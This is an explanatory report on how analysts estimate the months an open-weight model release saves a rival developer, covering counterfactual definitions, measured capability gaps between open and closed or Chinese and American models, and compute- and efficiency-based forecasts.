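# Methods for estimating how many months a model release saves a rival AI developer

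## What "months saved" means

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained AI model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download them. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. People who download them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it, and can train it further for their own purposes. Nobody can recall the copies. Most releases leave out the training code and data, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot rebuild the model from scratch without them.

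A rival developer that downloads a released model gains a capability it did not have to build. It might have gained that capability anyway, through its own work or someone else's release. The months saved are the time between when it gets the capability and when it would otherwise have had it.

### Why governments and labs ask

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered the question in a July 2024 report on open models. Its chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* describes how developers in "countries of concern" could use an American model instead of spending the time and money to build one, and study it for hints about architecture and training methods. They would also need fewer of the advanced chips that US export controls keep from them. NTIA said it was unknown how much US open models support AI development in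 those countries.

Politicians have reacted to open-weight models without waiting for an estimate of the months saved. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's open-weight Llama models for military purposes. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Michael McCaul responded by calling for a bill that could have effectively barred American developers from releasing weights.

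A government can still restrict a hosted model after release, because users reach it only through the developer's servers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how the Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A developer cannot switch off weights it has published, so an estimate of months saved is most useful before the release, when there is the least evidence for it.

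The rival need not be Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) counts most of the capable open-weight models as Chinese, including GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, so a Chinese lab can now ask how many months its release would save a developer elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese lab Z.AI, advises developers to compare a planned release with the tools and proprietary models already available.

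That comparison goes by the name of marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the risk that open models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. They ask an analyst to work through six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
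3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show what open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Six of seven published misuse studies were incomplete when checked against these steps. A rival lab that builds a better coding assistant is not misusing anything, but the subtraction used to measure added harm can also measure time saved. NTIA's *Background* adds that a future release should be credited only with what it adds beyond weights that are already public. This condition matters here because an older open model may have already given the rival most of what it needs.

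Marginal reasoning can mislead because, as Tse and colleagues warn, small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each release looks acceptable alone. The concept has also produced few numerical estimates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from August 2026, still says it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

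### The definition

Write T(with) for the date on which the rival reaches a stated capability given the release, and T(without) for the date on which it would have reached the same capability had the release not happened. The months saved are

S = T(without) − T(with).

If the developer publishes, T(with) eventually becomes a fact, but T(without), the counterfactual date, never does. If the developer holds the model back, the reverse is true. When the developer decides, both dates are still in the future. A published capability gap does not solve this problem. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, but that estimate compares two groups of models and includes no counterfactual.

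Even the date a rival started using the released model can be hard to observe. Weights run on any sufficiently powerful machine, and Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central data source shows everywhere open models go. An analyst may have to date the rival's use from its first product or paper, which could appear months after the use began.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policy, adds two rules. Commey measures time up to the first moment an actor can use an "adequate substitute" for the capability, obtained by any route, including independent development, theft, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and a competitor's release. Commey also separates the publication of weights from their effective use, and calls the time between them the absorption time. In that period the rival finds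 hardware, adapts the model and learns to work with it.

A hypothetical timeline illustrates both rules. A developer releases a model in January, and the rival is using it effectively by March. On its own, the rival would have trained an equal model in November. But another developer publishes a comparable model in August, and the rival could have used that one from October, after taking two months to absorb it.

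So T(with) is March. T(without) is October, since October comes before November. The release saves seven months.

Counting from the January release to the November training date gives ten months, which ignores both the absorption time and the August model. Counting from March to November gives eight, which corrects for absorption but still leaves out the August model. Eight months is the time the rival would lose if neither developer had published. It is also the time saved by the January release alone if the August release depended on it, say because the August developer built on the earlier model, since neither model would then have come out without the January release.

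### Using a model, training one, and what comes after

The calendar shows only when the rival can use the capability. People who worry about a release are often thinking of a different date, either when the rival can train such a model itself or when it reaches some later milestone, such as matching the leader's next model. Each of these dates has its own T(with) and T(without), and so its own number of months saved.

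Without the release, the rival's training date was November. The release could move it to September if the rival learns from the model's design or uses its outputs as training data. NTIA cites a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese labs had applied the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to reach similar performance. The date could also stay in November, because the weights come without the data and the training pipeline, and running a model doesn't teach a team how to make one. Or the date could slip to the following January. NTIA expects that some companies would use the free model in place of their own and put the money into products and marketing, and such a company may well train its own equal later than it otherwise would have. The saving on use is seven months in all three cases, while the saving on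 training is two months, zero, or minus two months.

The order of events in China fits more than one of these explanations. Meinhardt and colleagues report that many Chinese labs at first built on Llama and its architecture, but that the country's best models did not rely on American-trained models for long. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model a little more than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Building on Llama may have helped Chinese labs learn faster, or the strongest labs might have learned as fast without it.

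Rivals also learn from models whose weights are not released. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which a lab's breakthrough convinces other labs that the result is possible, and they put a lot of effort into reimplementing it. Since news of the model is enough to cause this, an analyst who compares an open release with complete silence will attribute to the weights some months that an announcement alone would have saved.

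### A head start or a faster pace

Another problem is that the saving observed at one milestone doesn't determine the savings at later ones. Suppose that without the release the rival would reach three successive milestones 12, 24 and 36 months from now, and that with the release it reaches the first in month 8. The release saves four months at the first milestone, but the savings at the second and third depend on how the release helped the rival.

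| Date without the release | One-time head start of 4 months | Progress 50% faster from now on | Help with this milestone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 8 (4 saved) | Month 8 (4 saved) | Month 8 (4 saved) |
| Month 24 | Month 20 (4 saved) | Month 16 (8 saved) | Month 24 (0 saved) |
| Month 36 | Month 32 (4 saved) | Month 24 (12 saved) | Month 36 (0 saved) |

A head start brings every later milestone forward by the same number of months, while a lasting rise in the rate of progress saves more months at each successive milestone. A single milestone isn't enough to tell which has occurred, so an estimate based on one milestone should not be applied to the next.

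A release can plausibly speed up a rival's research when the model is itself a research tool, for instance one that writes code or generates training data. But the rival works faster than it otherwise would have only until the date it would have got an equal tool elsewhere, which is October in the calendar example. Suppose the tool lets the rival's researchers work 50% faster, and the release gives it to them in March instead of October. In those seven months they do as much work as they would have done in ten and a half months at the old pace, which puts them three and a half months of work ahead. At the new pace that work takes two and a third months, so every milestone after October arrives two and a third months early. If the tool speeds up research by only 10%, the rival still gets it seven months early, but later milestones arrive only about 19 days early.

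These figures assume that the speed-up applies to all of the rival's work and that nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, limits its progress. If chips are the bottleneck, the speed-up could save the rival almost no time.

### What an estimate has to state

A bare "this release saved them seven months" leaves too much open to check. A usable estimate states:

- Which release. Weights alone differ from weights with a technical paper, training code or data, and the paper may do more for a rival's own training than the weights do.
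- Which rival. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to the original developer. The largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so absorption time differs from one group to the next.
- Which capability, and whether the date is for using it, training it or reaching something beyond it. Commey gives the example of a model that can stand in for another at finding software vulnerabilities but not at carrying out an intrusion on its own.
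- Compared with what. The alternative may be no release at all, a later release, or hosted access only.
- With what uncertainty. A range or a probability distribution is better than a single date, along with the assumptions that produce it.

The choice of alternative can change the estimate as much as any fact about the rival. Kapoor and colleagues allow the baseline to be hypothetical, such as access through the developer's own servers. In the calendar example, suppose the developer would otherwise have published in June. The rival would then have absorbed the model by August, so publishing in January saves it five months instead of seven. Now suppose the developer offers the model as a hosted service from January whether or not it publishes the weights. If the service meets the rival's need, publishing the weights saves no time. If the rival needs to retrain the model or run it offline,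 the service doesn't help and the saving is again seven months. Developers face this choice in practice. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

Uncertainty about when the rival would have built its own equal can change the expected saving as well as widen the range. Suppose the rival's model was as likely to arrive in September as in the following January, so that the average date is still November. A September model would have arrived before the rival could use the August release, so the saving would be six months. With a January model, the rival would have used the August release first, in October, so the saving would be seven months. The expected saving is six and a half months, but an analyst who uses only the average date gets seven.

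### Ways to estimate the missing date

Estimates usually start from measured capability gaps, which need a good deal of interpretation. Compute-to-capability models project when the rival could have trained an equal model with its own chips and algorithms. Waiting-time models estimate the rate at which each possible substitute would arrive and work out which would have come first. Lineage tracing checks the rival's architecture, code, weights and outputs for signs that it drew on the release. Other researchers measure how long developers took to reproduce or cite earlier results, or ask experts to estimate both dates, with and without the release. Comparison-group designs find a similar developer or period without access to the release and use its progress to estimate T(without). These methods have different weaknesses. A compute projection gives a date even for a rival that never used the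 release, while lineage evidence can prove that a rival used it but can't date the progress the rival would have made without it.

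## What measured capability gaps can and cannot show

A capability gap is easy to measure using only public test scores and release dates. But it compares two developers, so it approximates the months a release saves the rival only under certain conditions.

### Computing a gap

A measured capability gap is the time between the date the leader first reached the follower's best score and the date the follower reached it. The score can come from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or an index that combines several benchmarks.

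In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 64 days later. No open-weight model had scored higher by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

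A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so the gap on the follower's release days is smaller than the average gap over time. For example, if a lab releases a model every four months and is two months behind at each release, its gap grows from two months to six between releases and averages four.

### Deciding when the follower has caught up

Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so the analyst needs a rule for what counts as catching up. One method sets thresholds on a benchmark, for example every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones on 20 January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The method needs no common scale, but it gives the wrong gap if an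 important model was never tested. Also, the first model to cross a threshold has often scored high partly by chance. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so chance tends to widen the measured gap.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, used two other rules on Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. The first is a bracket, which gives the time since the nearest American model below Kimi K3's score and the time since the nearest one above it. The second fits a smooth trend line to each country's best models and measures the distance between the lines in months. Trend lines depend less on any single release, but they also hide a sudden change of pace.

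The choice of index matters as well. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, picks the capability, difficulty and slope values that together best reproduce all the observed scores. Artificial Analysis instead chooses the weights in its Intelligence Index by hand, and scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total.

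These choices produce five different gaps for Kimi K3:

| Index | Rule | Gap in months | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Bracket | 1.2–1.6 | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Trend lines | 2.9 | scaling01 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | First closed model to match or beat it | 3.1 | Raschka |
| ECI | Bracket | 4.4–5.3 | scaling01 |
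| ECI | Trend lines | 6.1 | scaling01 |

The choice of index affects the measured gap more than the choice of rule does. It also affects the forecast, since the trend lines show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on ECI.

The measured gap varies even more between single benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

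The scores are also uncertain. scaling01 gives Kimi K3 a preliminary ECI of 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. OpenAI's models were improving by about 14 points a year, so that interval spans more than three and a half months of OpenAI's progress.

### Published figures and why they differ

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. They considered the open model to have plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples.

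That rule is lenient. If the researchers had required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average would have been six months. Their earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. This comparison differs from the open–closed one, even though the leading Chinese models are nearly all open-weight and the leading American ones closed. Here, Epoch treated models as equal only if they were within one ECI point of each other. A China-only comparison also leaves out Meta's Llama models, which kept the open–closed gap smaller until mid-2024. And the seven-month average includes the long period between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the release of the first Chinese model to pass it, in May 2024.

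Public benchmarks also give smaller gaps than private ones. Judged by threshold crossings in 2026, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not openly available, and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. This is probably because developers of open models tune them more heavily towards public benchmarks or fail to keep the questions out of the training data. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason.

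The private figures are biased in the other direction. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy can score lower than the original. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private sets. The private figures are still probably the better guide for a rival that wants a model for its own work, since the rival's tasks are unlikely to resemble a public test closely.

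The gap also depends on the type of task. Hedlin cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a longer estimate in May 2026, saying that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Some comparisons give only a difference in scores. In July 2026, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete attack from a given vulnerability (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The American models ran arbitrary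 code on the target in an average of 20 of 41 scenarios, and Kimi K3 did so in none (InternetUA, *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися*, 2026). In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 attack steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

To turn 32.2% into months, an analyst would need to know when an American model first scored that high. For the attacks Kimi K3 never completed, the analyst can state only a minimum gap, the time since an American model first completed one. Threshold counts leave out such gaps until an open model closes them.

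### Looking backward and looking forward

All these measured gaps look backward, to the date when the leader was at the follower's present level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so it is a forecast. Suppose the leader is D points ahead and gains r(L) points a year, while the follower gains r(F). Then

backward-looking gap = D / r(L)

forward-looking gap = D / r(F).

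The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps are equal only if both developers improve at the same rate. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year and Moonshot 13.8. Epoch AI measured an average lead of eight points for closed models over open ones. At scaling01's rates, Anthropic would gain eight points in just under four months (the backward-looking gap), while Moonshot would take seven months (the forward-looking gap).

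Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at about 161. The trend line for all Chinese models reaches that score 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% band from 8.7 to 14.4 months. The trend line for Moonshot's models alone reaches it after 8.6 months, on 23 December 2026.

Raschka's data offer a rough check. On the Progress Index, which Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Fable 5, a model that scaling01 places one ECI point below Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about seven months after the Mythos announcement, seven weeks earlier than its trend line predicted. But Kimi K3 had also looked closer to the frontier on the Progress Index than on ECI, so Moonshot may not have reached 161 on ECI yet.

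### Why a gap is not a saving

Write L for the date on which the leader reached a capability. The observed gap, G, is T(with) − L. Without the release, the gap would have been T(without) − L. The difference between them is the saving, S, so

gap without the release = G + S.

Test scores and release dates can be used to measure the gap, G, but they don't constrain the months saved, S. A four-month gap is consistent with a release that saved nothing, if the rival would have been four months behind anyway, or with one that saved a year, if the rival would otherwise have been 16 months behind. The gap also reflects whatever the rival gained from all earlier releases, so a small gap could mean that the rival is strong or that it has had a lot of help.

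Changes in the gap are not much more informative. scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for an unnatural acceleration on the Artificial Analysis index, and found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. scaling01 does not think this is a good estimate. Following may be easier than leading, the index tests visible skills that labs can train for, and the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese labs. The finding also conflicts with the 17 benchmarks, on which the gap between open and closed models had been growing since January 2025. If the direction of the trend depends on the tests, an analyst can't use it to date the effect of distillation or of a release.

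Published gaps also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. If the leader holds models back for longer than the follower does, the real gap is larger than the published one. Holding models back can also shrink the published gap when the follower has had no help. scaling01 suspects this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent catch-up, because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models at the time.

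For estimates of months saved, the delay on the rival's side matters more. If a rival uses its models internally for two months before publishing them, its publication dates lag its capabilities by two months. The error cancels if the analyst uses publication dates for both T(with) and T(without). But if T(with) is the day the rival began using downloaded weights and T(without) is the day it would have published its own model, the estimated saving is two months too long.

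### When a forward-looking gap comes close

Suppose a developer publishes a model today that the rival would otherwise match in F months, and suppose that the rival needs A months to absorb it. Then

S = F − A.

If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Moonshot had needed two months to absorb them, the saving by Moonshot's own trend line would have been 8.6 − 2 = 6.6 months. With the seven months suggested by Raschka's data, it would have been five. This calculation rests on several assumptions:

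- **F is the rival's distance from the released model.** Its distance from the frontier is a different number. Moonshot was about three months behind the frontier when Amazon published Ergo, but Kimi K3.1 Pro already scored higher than Ergo. On this measure, Ergo saved Moonshot nothing.
- **No substitute arrives first.** Take a lab that would have needed 15 months to match Mythos Preview alone. If Kimi K3.1 Pro was an adequate substitute, the lab could have downloaded it after seven months and been using it after nine. An April release of Mythos Preview would then have saved it seven months, whereas F − A gives 13.
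- **The rival's trend would continue without the release.** A fitted trend includes the help that the rival got from earlier releases and from distillation. That is reasonable if the developer withholds one model and the other sources stay open. If several developers stopped publishing together, the trend would be too steep and F too short.
- **Equal scores mean equal usefulness.** Kimi K3 was within two months of the frontier on one general index and far behind on building exploits. A rival that wants a model for cyber work needs an F measured on cyber tasks.

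Even if all of these hold, the result is only the saving on use.

### Homegrown and US-derived capability

The third assumption, that the rival's trend would continue, is close to the subject of *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026). They want American labs to be able to slow down, or "pace", frontier development to allow more time for safety and security work. They argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the US slowed, and that the present gap is a poor guide to whether China would catch up in the meantime.

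They divide Chinese AI capability into two parts. The homegrown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation of American models, purchased training environments, espionage, returning staff, and the use of American models as tools. They give distillation particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot and the US could act to limit it.

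The same measured gap can take a rival more or less time to close, depending on how much of its progress relies on the leader's models. Suppose a rival is eight ECI points behind, gains 14 points a year, and the leader stops advancing. The rival would catch up in just under seven months if its pace didn't change. If half of its progress depended on the leader's models and that half disappeared at once, it would need almost 14 months. In practice, the help would probably fade more slowly, because the rival could keep learning from the leader's last model until it caught up.

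Releasing a model's weights adds to the US-derived part, because a rival can distil the model or use it as a tool on its own machines. To estimate from the split how much time the release saved, an analyst would need to know how much of the rival's progress depended on it, and the measured gap doesn't show that.

Forecasts of a wider gap come closer to estimating the months saved. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. If these restrictions alone widened the gap from Raschka's three months to nine, access to the blocked inputs would have been saving Chinese developers about six months. But that estimate would combine the effects of chips and distillation, and the two gap figures may not come from the same index.

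Computing power may also be a better measure of a leader's advantage than months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American edge over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that the US may therefore lose little by slowing down. If so, how long a rival takes to catch a leader that has slowed depends more on the rival's chips than on how many months behind it started.

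## Modelling when the rival would have trained an equal model itself

A developer's chips limit how large a model it can train. An analyst can therefore estimate T(without) by working out when the rival will have enough computing power to train a model equal to the released one. This gives the forward-looking gap, F, without extending a trend line through the rival's test scores.

### The formula

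The calculation starts from the released model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) its developer used to train it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use a standard approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. This step is fairly easy for an open-weight release because anyone can count the parameters and the developer often states the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of July 2024. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

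The rival may not need that much compute, since developers keep finding algorithms and data that reach the same capability with less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes how researchers account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one, each unit spent on it counts as three units of effective compute.

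The estimate then takes four steps:

1. Estimate E\*, the effective compute of the released model.
2. Estimate E0, the effective compute of the largest training run the rival could start today.
3. Estimate c and a, the factors by which the rival's compute and its efficiency grow each year.
4. Calculate the delay in years:

delay = ln(E\*/E0) / (ln c + ln a) + training time

The logarithms are there because growth compounds. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the effective compute it needs, and its compute and efficiency both triple every year. Its effective compute then grows ninefold a year, so it closes the gap in 12.6 months. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while compute still triples, it needs 8.1 months.

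Adding a three-month training run, a length Epoch AI uses as an example, raises the delays to 15.6 and 11.1 months. An analyst who measures E0 from models the rival has just finished, rather than from runs it could start, should leave out the training time, because those models are already trained.

The estimated wait is usually more sensitive to proportional errors in the growth rates than in the shortfall. In the first example, doubling the shortfall adds 3.8 months to the wait, whether the original shortfall was twofold or two-hundredfold. Halving the sum of the growth rates doubles the wait.

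### What the release changes

The delay, F, ends when the rival could first use a model of its own, so the release still brings use forward by F − A, where A is the time the rival needs to absorb the released model. If F is 15.6 months and A is two months, the release saves 13.6 months, provided no substitute arrives first.

The saving on training is smaller. Suppose the rival learns enough from the release, by distilling it or copying its design, to multiply its own efficiency by k. The shortfall shrinks by the same factor, and the release brings the training date forward by

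saving in years = ln k / (ln c + ln a)

For k = 3, the release saves the rival six months if compute and efficiency both triple each year, and 3.9 months if efficiency instead grows tenfold. The shortfall and the training time do not affect the saving, because they are the same with and without the release. However, if k is larger than the shortfall, the rival can start training at once, and the saving equals the whole wait for compute.

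The growth rates are in the denominator, so the same help saves a fast-growing rival fewer months than a slow-growing one.

The multiplier k also has to be relative to what the rival would have used otherwise. If distilling a hosted model already triples the rival's efficiency, and adding the open release would quadruple it, the release itself contributes a factor of 4/3. It therefore saves 1.6 months, whereas k = 4 would give 7.6.

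How long the saving lasts depends on where k comes from. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to match a capability level that a larger model has already reached, but doesn't give access to higher levels. It therefore helps the rival reach this milestone but may not help with the next. A better architecture or training method can be used in every later model, so it acts more like a lasting head start.

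### How much compute the rival has

Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one between countries, but at about 3.5 to one between one leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined.

If these ratios were the shortfall, and compute and efficiency both tripled yearly, the wait would be 6.8 months for a ratio of 3.5, 12 months for nine and 12.6 months for ten. But a lab's total compute doesn't determine the size of its largest training run, because labs also use compute to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. A lab with few chips could match a larger competitor's training run by giving up other work.

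Outsiders also struggle to find out how much compute a rival has. Moonshot faced allegations that it had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop Kimi K3, according to Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*. In The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, says that Chinese companies can easily rent processors abroad. A count of the chips inside China would leave these out. If a rival has three times the compute an analyst estimates, the estimated wait is six months too long at the illustrative growth rates.

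### How fast that compute grows

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Several well-known Chinese models show nothing like that growth. Epoch AI gives these figures:

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
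| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

The labs' total budgets may still have grown, with the extra going into experiments. But if training runs stay the same size, efficiency gains have to close the whole shortfall. If efficiency triples each year, closing a tenfold shortfall then takes 25.2 months instead of 12.6.

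Export controls can also change the growth rate. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reports that, after the rule was announced, Moonshot dropped a plan to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing.

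The formula can convert that expectation into a growth rate. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months. If the same threefold growth takes a year, the annual rate is only threefold, as it would be if compute stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same pace. A release with k = 3 would then save Moonshot a year instead of six months. Chip restrictions that slow a rival therefore increase the number of months a later release saves it.

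The steps may differ in size, though. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) describes plans for a model significantly larger than Kimi K3, so a longer interval could be partly due to the model's size.

### How fast efficiency grows

Researchers disagree about this input more than any other. They mostly estimate it in one of two ways.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a statistical model. They took three families of Llama models, assumed that all models in a family had the same training recipe, and measured how much capability rose with compute. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. They then subtracted the part that compute explains from the capability of each frontier model. The remainder, which they attribute to better algorithms and data,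 rose by 0.297 units a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This figure depends heavily on the slope of 0.168. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold gain a year, and Llama 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain. Including statistical error widens the range to between no gain and a fiftyfold gain.

The other approach tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a fixed score. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for a series of score levels on the Artificial Analysis index. Compute fell 16-fold per year at the median level and almost 60-fold in a weighted average. Estimates for single levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, since some of the trend lines were based on only two or three record-setting models. Overall, MIRI expected a 20-fold fall in the following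 year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

Other estimates are lower. Epoch AI lists two estimates of threefold a year, one by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) and one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put the gain at three- to fourfold, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei. Mertens and colleagues compared 809 models and found that progress shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, a gain of roughly 3.5-fold a year.

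The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and Besiroglu's threefold estimate covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, but not post-training, which includes the reasoning training behind much recent progress. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The Chinese models offer a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which came 13 months later, used the same estimated compute, but Epoch AI scores Kimi K2 9.4 points higher on ECI. Within the Llama 3.1 family, a tenfold increase in compute added about 6.4 points. At that rate, Kimi K2 was 29 times as efficient as Qwen2-72B, a gain of about 21-fold a year. That gain falls to between six- and eightfold if the slope, the number of points added per tenfold increase in compute, is as steep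 as in the two older Llama families. Ho and colleagues are themselves suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope.

### The range these inputs give

The table shows what each estimate implies for a rival with a tenfold shortfall, leaving out training time. All results are in months.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Source | Wait if compute triples | Wait if compute is flat | Saved by k = 3 if compute triples | Saved by k = 3 if compute is flat |
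|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 15.4 | 39.9 | 7.4 | 19.0 |
| 3× | Ho and Besiroglu; Whitfill | 12.6 | 25.2 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 9.6 | 15.4 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 8.1 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 20× | MIRI | 6.7 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 5.5 | 7.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

With Parrack's lab-to-lab shortfall of 3.5, compute growing 4.1-fold a year and efficiency growing fiftyfold a year, the wait falls to 2.8 months. Published inputs therefore give waits from about three months to more than three years. The estimates in the middle of the table are more plausible than those at the ends, but even they vary by a factor of two or more.

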